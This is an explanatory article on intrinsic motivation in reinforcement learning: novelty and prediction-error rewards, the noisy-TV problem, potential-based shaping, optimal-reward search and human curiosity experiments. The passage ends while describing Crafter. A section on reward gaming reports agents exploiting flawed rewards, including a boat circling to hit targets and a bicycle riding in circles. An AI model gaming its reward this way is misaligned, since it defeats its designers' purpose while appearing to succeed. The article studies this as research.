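# Why intrinsic motivation helps reinforcement learning agents when external rewards are hard to specify, and why it stalls in large environments

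## The basic ideas of reward, exploration and intrinsic motivation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Usually a person writes the rule that assigns the reward, basing it on a task such as scoring points in a game. In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed the term for training an agent on a reward that comes from its own experience, for instance from how novel or unpredictable an observation is. This helps when the task's reward is hard to specify because the agent gets feedback during the long stretches in which the task gives none, which leads it to places that random behaviour would almost never reach. The gains tend to stall in large environments because novelty and surprise are only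 stand-ins for usefulness, and a large environment contains a lot that is new or surprising but irrelevant to the task.

### A robot in a house

Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup from the bedroom to the kitchen sink. The robot is the agent and the house is its environment. At each moment the house is in some *state*: where the robot stands, which doors are open, where the cup is. The robot picks an *action*, such as rolling forward or closing its gripper. The state changes, and the robot receives a reward, which may be zero. Its *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

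return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 300 steps away adds only about 0.05 to the return.

The *extrinsic reward* is the reward that the designer attaches to the task. It is *sparse* if the robot gets 1 when the cup lands in the sink and 0 at every other step. It is *dense* if the robot gets feedback at nearly every step, such as a small reward for each metre of progress towards the sink. Standard algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action, which is often enough with a dense reward. With a sparse reward they may have nothing to learn from, because every policy that fails to deliver the cup gets zero. If delivery takes 20 correct choices in a row, each among four possible actions, random guessing succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Random steps also tend to cancel out. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas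 (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, point out that an agent exploring this way stays near its starting point because its successive actions aren't consistently related.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. An agent trained on this reward alone never found the goal. When the researchers added a reward for surprise, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

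### Combining the two rewards

The usual way to add an intrinsic reward is a weighted sum, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write in this form:

r = r_ext + β·r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and β weights the intrinsic reward. With β = 0, the robot receives only the sink reward. A large β can make the robot neglect the task. Suppose β·r_int averages 0.02 per step for as long as the robot keeps roaming the house. At γ = 0.99, endless roaming has a discounted return of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, twice the maximum return from a single delivery of the cup, so the best policy under the combined reward may well be to leave the cup where it is.

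Many intrinsic rewards fade as the house becomes familiar. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, considers this an advantage because a temporary bonus tends not to disturb the final policy. However, Aubret and colleagues note that while the bonus is changing, there is generally no single fixed policy that is best. The size of an intrinsic reward also varies between environments and over the course of training, so a β that works in one house may fail in the next. Many implementations therefore rescale the intrinsic reward during training. For some of their game experiments, Burda and colleagues gave the extrinsic reward a weight of 1.0 and the intrinsic reward a weight of 0.01, without tuning, and left the best mixture as an open question.

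An intrinsic reward has two different uses, and evidence that it helps in one doesn't necessarily show that it helps in the other. In the formula above, it is a *bonus* added to a task reward, and the designer can judge it by whether the cup reaches the sink sooner. In *reward-free pretraining*, the robot first roams the house with no task, guided by intrinsic reward alone. Someone later asks it to move cups, hoping that what it has learned will speed things up. *CIG* (2026) gives a strict version of this setting, in which the agent's only objective is to collect the experience that is most informative about how the environment responds to its actions.

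Pretraining is harder to evaluate because the benefit, if any, comes later. Baldassarre suggests dividing the agent's life into an intrinsic phase and an extrinsic phase and scoring only the extrinsic one. The REAL robotics competition worked this way. A simulated arm with a camera and a gripper first interacted freely with some objects, with no goal or reward from the organisers, and then had to recreate object arrangements that the organisers had sampled.

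### What an agent can reward itself for

Whether a motivation is intrinsic does not depend on whether it arises inside the agent, although the word suggests that it does. Baldassarre classes hunger as extrinsic, even though it arises inside the body, because it serves to obtain a material resource. A novel object outside the body can trigger an intrinsic motivation. As a practical test for machines, Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires the reward to depend only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden properties of the environment.

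Several kinds of reward pass this test. A *novelty bonus* is larger for states the agent has seen less often, so the robot gets a larger reward for entering a new room than for crossing the hallway it uses all day. The simplest version counts visits. A *prediction-error reward* is the gap between what the agent predicts will happen next and what does happen. The robot gets a large reward the first time it pulls a drawer, because it can't yet predict the result. A reward for *learning progress* depends on how fast that gap is closing, so the robot gets a reward for pulling the drawer while its predictions are improving, but not once they are good.

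*Empowerment* measures the agent's influence over its future observations. Formally it is the largest possible mutual information between an action A and the state S′ that follows, given the present state s:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a|s) of I(A; S′ | s)

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the action. Belikov gives the example of a grid cell with open cells on all four sides. The four moves lead to four different places, so empowerment is 2 bits. In a dead end, walls block three of the four moves and the robot stays where it is, so only two outcomes remain and empowerment falls to 1 bit. A robot with this reward would prefer the middle of a room to a closet.

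Rewards for *skill diversity* apply to a set of behaviours. A *skill* is a behaviour that the agent can perform on demand, usually a policy with a label attached. In Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN), the agent draws a label at the start of each run. It then earns reward when its label can be identified from the states it visits, and also for keeping its actions varied. A household robot might learn to circle the kitchen table for label 1 and wait by the window for label 2. These behaviours earn the label part of the reward because they are easy to tell apart, whether or not they are useful to anyone.

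In *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) proposed a typology that much of the field still uses. *Knowledge-based* rewards depend on how well the agent can model its environment, with prediction error as the standard example. *Competence-based* rewards depend on how well the agent can achieve goals. As Baldassarre describes it, a novelty signal requires one check against memory, and a prediction signal requires a forecast and a comparison. For a competence signal, a robot whose goal is to put a cup on a shelf has to try to do so, perhaps over many steps, and then check whether the cup is there. Competence-based rewards therefore presuppose goals, so an agent without a task needs some other source of them.

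Researchers draw the borders of this typology differently. Aubret and colleagues classify visit counts and empowerment under the acquisition of knowledge. Baldassarre puts both among "other" intrinsic motivations because neither measures what a learning component of the agent knows. A count records how often a state occurred, and empowerment describes the agent's actions and surroundings. The disagreement matters mainly for claims about "knowledge-based methods" as a group, which may or may not include count-based methods.

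### The noisy television

A robot that maximises prediction error may get stuck in front of a television showing random static in the living room. It cannot predict the next frame, so every frame earns it a reward. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on from one that the robot can operate with a remote control, which lets it create its own surprises.

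The cause becomes clear when one splits the error in two. One part comes from ignorance and shrinks as the agent gathers data; the technical term is *epistemic* uncertainty. The other part comes from randomness in the environment and stays however much data arrives, and this is *aleatoric* uncertainty. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, isolate the learnable part by subtraction:

learnable error = e(s, a | θ_now) − E[e(s, a | θ_∞)]

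The term e(s, a | θ_now) is the error that the agent's current prediction model makes for action a in state s. The subtracted term, called the noise floor, is the average error that the same model would still make after unlimited training.

If the television flickers at random between black (0) and white (1), the best possible forecast is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. Suppose the robot's forecast for the drawer is also wrong by 0.5 at first, but has no error once the robot has learned how the drawer opens. Both objects then give the same prediction-error reward on the first day, but a month later only the television still gives any. If the error that remains after learning is subtracted from the reward, the drawer earns 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 on the first day, and the television earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from the start.

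But the robot does not know the noise floor. Bhaskara and Wang show that two reward schemes published by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991 estimate it differently. The first rewards raw prediction error, which assumes a floor of zero and is right only in a fully predictable world. The second, an early form of learning progress, rewards the improvement after one training step. It uses the error that remains after that step as its estimate of the floor, but this is a single noisy sample, and a poor one until the model has nearly finished learning. Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network to estimate the floor.

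Randomness is also only one source of prediction error. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four: too little data, randomness in what the agent is predicting, a model that lacks necessary information or is too simple, and training that fails to find the best model available. Prediction error is a good guide to exploration only when it comes from too little data. Missing information is easy to overlook because it can cause errors even when nothing is random. If a person follows a strict routine and moves the cup while the robot is in another room, the robot will keep mispredicting the cup's location, just as it would if the location were random.

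In the *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment by putting a television in their nine-room maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when trained for long enough. These agents also received a reward for reaching the goal, which could draw them away from the television. An agent in reward-free pretraining would not have that reward.

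Other intrinsic rewards can go wrong in a similar way. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At start-up the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and playing with a display whose random digits and colours follow a rule the agent already knows. Policies that maximise surprise skip the inspection. So do policies that maximise empowerment, because pressing buttons changes the digits, and so do policies that maximise a particular count-based bonus over 64 steps or more. These policies are optimal for their rewards, so better training would not fix the problem.

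### What "large" means

The claim that intrinsic rewards stall in large environments is hard to assess without defining "large". It may refer to the *number of states*. A robot that can stand in 100 places in a house with 20 drawers, each open or shut, faces 100 × 2²⁰ states, or about 105 million. If the robot sees the house through a camera, the number is far greater. Burda and colleagues observe that most states will then occur at most once, which makes a plain count of visits nearly useless.

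Size may instead mean the *number of steps to the goal*. In a long corridor with few states, the sink can still be a thousand steps away. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that researchers often use to test exploration, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Size may also mean the *number of possible goals*, which matters most for an agent that practises skills before it has a task. Any state can serve as a goal, as Aubret and colleagues remark, so the 20 drawers that multiply the states also multiply the things the robot might practise, without lengthening the route to the sink.

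Larger environments often bring other difficulties that are easy to mistake for the effects of size. A bigger house usually means *partial observation*, since the camera shows one room at a time. It also tends to contain more sources of *randomness*, such as televisions and pets. Many game benchmarks use *procedurally generated levels*, in which a program builds a new layout for every attempt, so a robot that has counted its visits to one house is then placed in a different one. The extrinsic reward may also become sparser. Most of these factors change at once between a small grid and a large 3D game, so any of them could cause a drop in performance. The maze experiments of Burda and colleagues are narrower but more informative on this point, because the nine rooms stay the same while the curiosity reward and the television are either present or absent.

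## Why external rewards are hard to write

Intrinsic rewards are appealing largely because good extrinsic rewards are hard to write. A sparse reward, given only when a robot gets a cup into the sink, specifies the task correctly but gives the robot very little to learn from. A dense reward for signs of progress provides feedback from the start, but the robot may find easier ways to produce those signs than doing the task. For example, if it gets a small reward for every metre it moves towards the sink and no penalty for moving away, it can collect more reward by rolling up and down the hallway than by delivering the cup.

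Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) report in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that the reward matching the true measure of success is often sparse, so experts usually replace it with a dense one and adjust it by hand until the agent learns. This goes against the field's standard textbook, in which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to communicate what they want, not how to achieve it. Sutton and Barto depart from this advice themselves when they add an exploration bonus to the reward for one of their agents.

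### Reward gaming

An agent *games* a reward when it earns a lot of it in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives an example from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent trained on it found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

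The researchers used the game's existing score as the reward, assuming that it reflected the goal of finishing. That assumption may be reasonable for human players, who usually want to finish. A reward of 1 only for crossing the finish line would have given the boat no reason to stay in the lagoon, but an untrained boat might never have reached the line to receive it. OpenAI suggested that agents could instead learn from human demonstrations, from human ratings of their behaviour, or from the rewards of many similar games. It also warned that rewards carried over from other games could be faulty. If driving off the road carries only a small penalty in the training games, the agent may treat it as unimportant in a setting where it is dangerous.

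A designer might settle for an imperfect stand-in reward that is safe, meaning that an agent never does worse on the real task by earning more of it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) proves that such stand-ins are very rare. If the agent can adopt any stochastic policy, meaning any assignment of probabilities to actions, a stand-in is safe only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward or if one of the two rewards is constant. Other safe stand-ins do exist when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. The proof shows that an agent could earn more of an unsafe stand-in while doing worse on the real task, but not that training will lead it to do so.

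### Potential-based shaping

*Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards to guide learning. In 1999, three researchers worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus

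F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent thus earns extra for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back.

In lecture slides with the same title, Klassen (2016) illustrates the idea with a bicycle that has to travel along a row of four positions to a goal, with no discounting. Each move earns a reward of −1, except the final move into the goal, which earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A move to the right now earns 2 and a move to the left still earns −1, so going back and forth earns 1 every two moves, indefinitely. The direct route earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106, and the bicycle passes that total after a little more than 200 moves back and forth. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a more complicated simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away, and it drove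 in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

If the four positions instead have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9, a move to the right still earns 2, but a move to the left loses 4. Going back and forth then loses 2 every two moves, as it did before the designer added anything. The potentials add the same 9 points to every route from the start to the goal, however long it is.

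The general proof relies on the same cancellation. Over a run of T steps, the shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With γ below 1 and a bounded Φ, the first term shrinks to nothing as the run gets longer. What remains depends only on the starting state. If Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, shaping changes it to

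Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted term is the same for every action in that state, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that this equation holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Without discounting, the proof also requires the goal's potential to be zero. In the bicycle example, subtracting 9 from every potential would meet this requirement without changing the differences between them.

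Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is safe unless the designer knows more about the environment. Intrinsic rewards are usually not safe in this sense. A robot that gets a small bonus for every step it roams collects that bonus again each time it loops through the house, whereas differences in potential would cancel out over the loop.

The guarantee doesn't specify how to choose Φ. The ideal choice is the best return achievable from each state, because all the optimal values in the shaped task then become zero and learning is easy. But a designer who knew those values would already have most of the solution. Klassen describes how the 1999 experiments approximated them. In a grid where each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8, the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a state eight squares away had a potential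 of −10. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order, and the potential rose from −0.9t with no flags to −0.1t with all four, where t was an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. To use either formula, the designer must know where the goal is, and the second also requires a list of subgoals. A similar formula for the robot in the house would require a floor plan.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without them whose initial value estimates already include Φ. The designer's potential is therefore a first guess about which states are good. A poor guess can't change the best policy, but the agent has to unlearn it. Similarly, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* attributes much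 of a simulated two-legged robot's faster learning in earlier work to the quality of the reference motions used to build its potential.

### When the best reward differs from the goal

Potential-based shaping protects the optimal policy, but an agent with a short life and a crude learning method may never get near that policy. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, therefore judge a reward by what a particular agent achieves while learning from it. Their framework separates the designer's measure of success, which they call *fitness* because of the parallel with evolution, from the reward that the agent tries to maximise. The optimal reward is

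r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's whole history of learning with reward r in an environment drawn from some range, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) point out in a follow-up article, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, that fitness itself is one of the candidate rewards, so the optimal reward can never do worse than rewarding fitness directly, and it may do better.

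A limited agent can do better with a reward that differs from the designer's goal. An agent that must discover the layout of its world by trial and error may benefit from a reward for things that tend to matter later, though it would not need one if it could work out the best policy at once. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of limited agents.

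One experiment used a 6 × 6 grid with a box in each of two randomly chosen corners. A closed box could contain food. When the agent opened a box, it stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat during that step or the food escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. In one condition, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it did during that time could raise its fitness.

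The researchers searched through 54,000 reward functions, each based only on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. The best one in this condition gave the following rewards:

| Situation | Best reward found | Best reward based on fitness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 | −0.01 |

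The difference in the last row matters most. Under the best reward, opening a box briefly spared the agent a penalty of 0.05, even when the box was empty. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes and learning the way between them, so it could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. The agent with the fitness-based reward had to learn from step 10,000 onwards that opening boxes led to food. It also tended to wait beside one box, while the other agent ran between the two and ate more. Some rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take enough time to eat.

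Singh and colleagues concluded that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Eating and opening an empty box can both earn reward because they raise fitness, eating directly and opening the box indirectly.

The experiment is good evidence that a reward for play can serve a designer who cares only about food. It is weaker evidence about large environments, because the grid never grew and the agent could always see its own position and the state of both boxes. The search also required a lot of computation. Testing 54,000 candidates for 20,000 steps in each of 200 sampled environments takes about 216 billion simulated steps, before any variation in the agent's learning settings. Some of the benefit had little to do with play. The agent's value estimates started near zero, so negative rewards for hunger made untried actions look better than familiar ones, which encouraged exploration.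 The optimal reward therefore partly corrects for the quirks of a particular learning algorithm and may be a poor choice for another.

Later methods make the search more efficient. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), replaces exhaustive search with gradual adjustment. Their intrinsic reward is a weighted sum of events, such as eating or drinking, and the method adjusts the weights so that this reward pushes the policy in the same direction as the extrinsic reward would. They report faster learning and better results than with the comparison methods in five test domains. However, a person still chooses the events, and the method needs the extrinsic reward to guide the adjustments.

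### How practitioners write rewards

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 percent said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. An earlier review of reinforcement learning for autonomous driving found the same practice in every publication it covered.

To study the consequences, they adapted a second test world from Singh and colleagues, called Hungry-Thirsty. Food is in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. The score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. In the original version, the best of 3,240 reward functions included a small penalty for thirst, although drinking didn't directly increase fitness. The ideal penalty was 0.04, compared with a reward of up to 1 for eating. Larger penalties could keep the agent drinking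 when it should have been eating.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards, changing one setting of the learning algorithm at a time. Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 changed the ranking of the rewards almost completely. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Changing the algorithm could matter just as much. One reward produced an average total score of 232,055 with one deep learning algorithm and 107 with another. These results fit the optimal-reward framework, in which a reward is good only for a given agent. They also make algorithms harder to compare, because tuning a reward on one algorithm gives that algorithm an advantage.

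The researchers then asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly students at US research universities, to train the best agent they could in an hour. The available algorithms could all learn from the plain sparse score, yet 97 percent of the participants shaped the reward. Only 47 percent submitted a reward whose best policy still solved the task in every layout. Twenty-two people had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. Of these, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

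Most of the invalid rewards arose because participants rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards, without considering how they would add up over time. One person gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible. Suppose that food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids. The agent earns 0.3 per step by drinking. It earns 0.7 more per step by eating, but only until thirst returns, after ten steps on average. On the walk back to the water, it earns about 1.3 less per step than it would have by drinking. So a trip to the food gains about 7 and loses about 12, even if the agent is lucky enough to get there before it becomes thirsty.

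When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the submitted rewards were valid, compared with 47 percent when they were in opposite corners. This suggests that hand-written rewards also become less reliable as a task requires more steps, although the evidence comes from one toy world and a small group of people. Real tasks may well be harder to specify, because many applications lack the exact measure of success that Hungry-Thirsty has.

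Automation could take over much of this trial and error. A language model might draft hundreds of rewards, and a program might test them overnight. But the program would still need a measure of success to choose among the drafts, and any flaw in that measure could let a bad reward score well.

### What an intrinsic reward leaves unspecified

The case for intrinsic reward is strongest when a designer can recognise success but can't specify the steps that lead to it. The designer can then keep the sparse reward, which defines the task correctly, and use an intrinsic bonus to give the agent feedback along the way. Burda and colleagues argue that this scales better than writing a dense reward by hand for every new environment. The designer still has to write the sparse reward and choose a weight for the bonus that keeps it from dominating that reward.

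Reward-free pretraining lets the designer postpone specifying the task, but someone must still specify it eventually. After a month of exploring a house, a robot may have learned how every drawer opens but still have no reason to put a cup in the sink. Information about the task may also leak into pretraining. Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game because it can reveal what the game rewards. For example, in the Atari game Breakout, an artificial reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

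Methods in which an agent practises reaching goals need a designer even earlier. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) observe in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that most of these methods rely on people to define the possible goals and the test for achieving each one, and that people usually do so with the eventual task in mind. They instead use a language model to suggest goals. They argue that without some guidance, an agent looking for novelty in a house could spend its time trying every possible arrangement of the furniture.

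## Evidence from animals, children and adults

People and many other animals explore when nobody rewards them for it, which is a large part of the reason to expect that a machine could learn something useful in the same way. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, describe the two theories that dominated psychology from the 1940s to the 1960s. According to B. F. Skinner's operant theory, rewards such as food or money motivate all behaviour. According to Clark Hull's learning theory, the motive is always a physiological drive, such as hunger, or something derived from one. Unrewarded exploration troubled psychologists because neither theory had an obvious place for curiosity.

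### Puzzles, lights and competence

The psychologist Harry Harlow used the phrase "intrinsically motivated" in the title of his 1950 study of monkeys solving complex puzzles. Baldassarre lists the study among the findings that were hard to explain with the older theories, because the monkeys took up the puzzles spontaneously. A photograph in a Macmillan psychology textbook shows young monkeys in Harlow's laboratory trying to open a complicated lock with no reward on offer. Skinner's theory requires a reward, but there was none apart from the activity itself, and Hull's theory requires a bodily need, which opening a lock does not satisfy.

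In 1954, A. K. Myers and N. E. Miller reported that they had looked for a learned drive based on hunger and failed to find one, and they presented their results as evidence of learning motivated by exploration. Their results weigh against an explanation that a follower of Hull could give, that the monkeys liked handling objects only because handling had often led to food. Baldassarre also mentions a 1955 experiment by Kish, in which animals learned to make a response when a neutral event, such as a light coming on, followed it.

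Daniel Berlyne, who studied curiosity, emphasised the properties of the stimulus. He held that complex, unexpected or otherwise surprising things prompt an animal to explore and guide what it learns. Robert White, in a 1959 article on competence, emphasised action and used the word *effectance* for an animal's success in affecting its environment. This challenged Hull in particular, because a well-fed animal could still want to affect its environment. The rewards that researchers give to agents still reflect both ideas. Novelty bonuses and prediction-error rewards resemble Berlyne's account, and empowerment resembles White's.

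Ryan and Deci define intrinsic motivation as doing something "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) points out that people may read a book for either reason. To measure intrinsic motivation, experimenters often tell a participant that the work is over, leave them alone with the task and some distractions, and time how long they go back to it.

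Extrinsic rewards can weaken people's intrinsic motivation, but they don't have this effect in most agents. Ryan and Deci cite a meta-analysis in which virtually every kind of tangible reward that people expected for doing a task reduced their intrinsic motivation for it. Agents usually maximise a weighted sum of extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, in which a larger extrinsic reward doesn't change how the intrinsic one is calculated.

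The early studies established that exploration doesn't depend on food. They didn't determine what attracts an animal to a lock or a light, which a designer would need to know to write an intrinsic reward.

### Infants and medium surprise

An agent rewarded for prediction error prefers whatever surprises it most. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, tested whether infants do too. In their first experiment, 42 infants aged seven and eight months watched an animated box that repeatedly opened and closed, sometimes revealing a toy and sometimes empty. The probability of a toy ranged from 0 to 1 across displays, in steps of 0.05, and a display normally ran until the infant had looked away for one second.

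To put a number on surprise, the researchers used a simple statistical model that counts past events and estimates the probability p of the next one:

surprise = −log₂ p

The model initially treats a toy and an empty box as equally likely. After four toys in a row, it assigns a probability of 5/6 to another toy and 1/6 to an empty box. Another toy would then carry about 0.26 bits of surprise, and an empty box about 2.6 bits.

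Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away when an event carried around 1.25 bits of information, or had a probability of about 0.42. The effect was small and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). It was larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes with a different toy in each. Other researchers have found a similar preference for medium complexity in children and adults, according to *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience*.

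These results are evidence against raw surprise as the signal that holds infants' attention. They are weaker evidence for learning progress, because Kidd and colleagues didn't measure what the infants learned. A preference for medium surprise also wouldn't protect an agent from every noisy television. If a box contains a toy at random half the time, each opening provides about one bit of information, no matter how many times the agent has opened it. That is close to the infants' preferred rate, even though the agent soon has nothing more to learn from the box.

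### Adults and learning progress

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 adults in an online experiment chose between three activities they could learn and one they could not. In each activity, they guessed which of two foods monsters from a particular cartoon family liked, and found out immediately whether they were right. In two families, a single visible feature determined the preferred food, although one of these families also varied in an irrelevant feature. In the third, the food depended on a combination of two features, and in the fourth it was random. After 15 compulsory guesses about each family, participants made 250 more about whichever families they liked.

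The researchers told 196 of the participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They spent 37 percent of their free guesses on the random family. The other 186, who had no such goal, spent 23 percent on it and favoured the easiest family. The instruction to learn therefore led people to guess more often about the only family they could not learn, although on average they also ended up knowing more about the monsters.

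Ten and colleagues then modelled how attractive each family was to each person at each moment:

utility = w_PC · PC + w_LP · LP

PC is the proportion correct over the last 15 guesses about that family, and LP, for learning progress, is the change in that proportion from the earlier to the later part of those guesses. Someone who improves from 50 to 80 percent correct has an LP of 0.3. Guesses about the random family stay near 50 percent correct, so its LP stays near zero. The weights w_PC and w_LP vary from person to person. For more than 70 percent of participants in each group, the model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone or a random-choice model.

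Some participants chose mainly by low scores and others mainly by learning progress. Of those who followed progress, 64 percent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those who followed low scores. This is consistent with the idea that learning progress steers people away from noise. But nobody assigned participants to a strategy, so people who were better at the task may have had more progress to follow.

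Younger children show a similar pattern. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. They tended to pick characters that were newer to them and on which they could make more progress. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, also by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment in which participants stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more from it.

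The agreement between these findings and machine learning is not fully independent. According to *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, the learning-progress hypothesis has roots in artificial intelligence and robotics, so psychologists were partly testing an idea that engineers had already built into robots. Researchers also disagree about how to define learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for ignoring whether performance rises or falls and using only the size of the change, which would make a sudden drop as good a reason to explore as a sudden improvement. They think new experiments are needed to distinguish the competing definitions.

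### Novelty in a random maze

Finding a reward in a maze is harder than choosing a monster because it takes many steps instead of one, with no sign of progress along the way. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this case with 57 adults in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. Their environment had 61 states, each shown on a screen as a picture with three buttons. Six states formed a path to the goals, two were traps, and another 50 formed a random region that worked like a television with a remote control. A button in the fourth state of the path led to a random picture among the 50. From there, two buttons led to another random picture and one led back to the path.

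Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the layout made it almost certain that everyone would find only the same one. The researchers varied its value. People who had found 2 francs had good reason to keep looking, and they searched for about as long in the last round as in the second. They also spent more time in the random region than people who had found 3 or 4 francs. But some participants who had found the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random region, even though they knew that no goal was worth more. Poor memory of the route is unlikely to be the main reason, because 30 of the 57 could later reconstruct the entire path from the traps to the last state before the goals.

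The researchers fitted four reinforcement learning models to these choices. A model that sought novelty described most participants best. A model that sought information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about its environment, came second. The models that sought surprise or had no intrinsic reward did worse. The novelty model predicted more than 40 percent of individual actions in the first round, compared with 33 percent by chance, and more than 60 percent in the fifth. Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that a model with about 30 adjustable parameters is better understood as a summary of the data than as a theory of how people think.

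This result is hard to reconcile fully with the monster experiment. Modirshanechi and colleagues group measures of progress with information gain, so the closest relative of learning progress did worse than novelty in their comparison. One possible explanation is that the tasks gave people different information. Ten's participants saw after every guess whether they were improving, whereas people in the maze saw only new pictures and knew that money might be hidden behind one of them. Someone looking for a better goal has a reason to try unfamiliar places, even random ones. This explanation works less well for people who had already found 4 francs.

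Novelty may not be the best signal for a machine, even if people seek it. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), simulated agents explored more thoroughly when rewarded for information gain than when rewarded for novelty. This was true both for agents that stored their knowledge in a table and for those with a more complex learned model of the world.

### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

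None of these experiments varied the size of the environment, and even 61 states is very few for a video game. Crafter, a game Danijar Hafner introduced in 2021, is much larger. It resembles a two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft. The player moves a character around a grid, sees only the area nearby, and has to find food and water, sleep, and survive attacks. The player can also gather wood and stone to make tools. When the character's health reaches zero, the attempt ends and the player starts again with nothing on a newly generated map.

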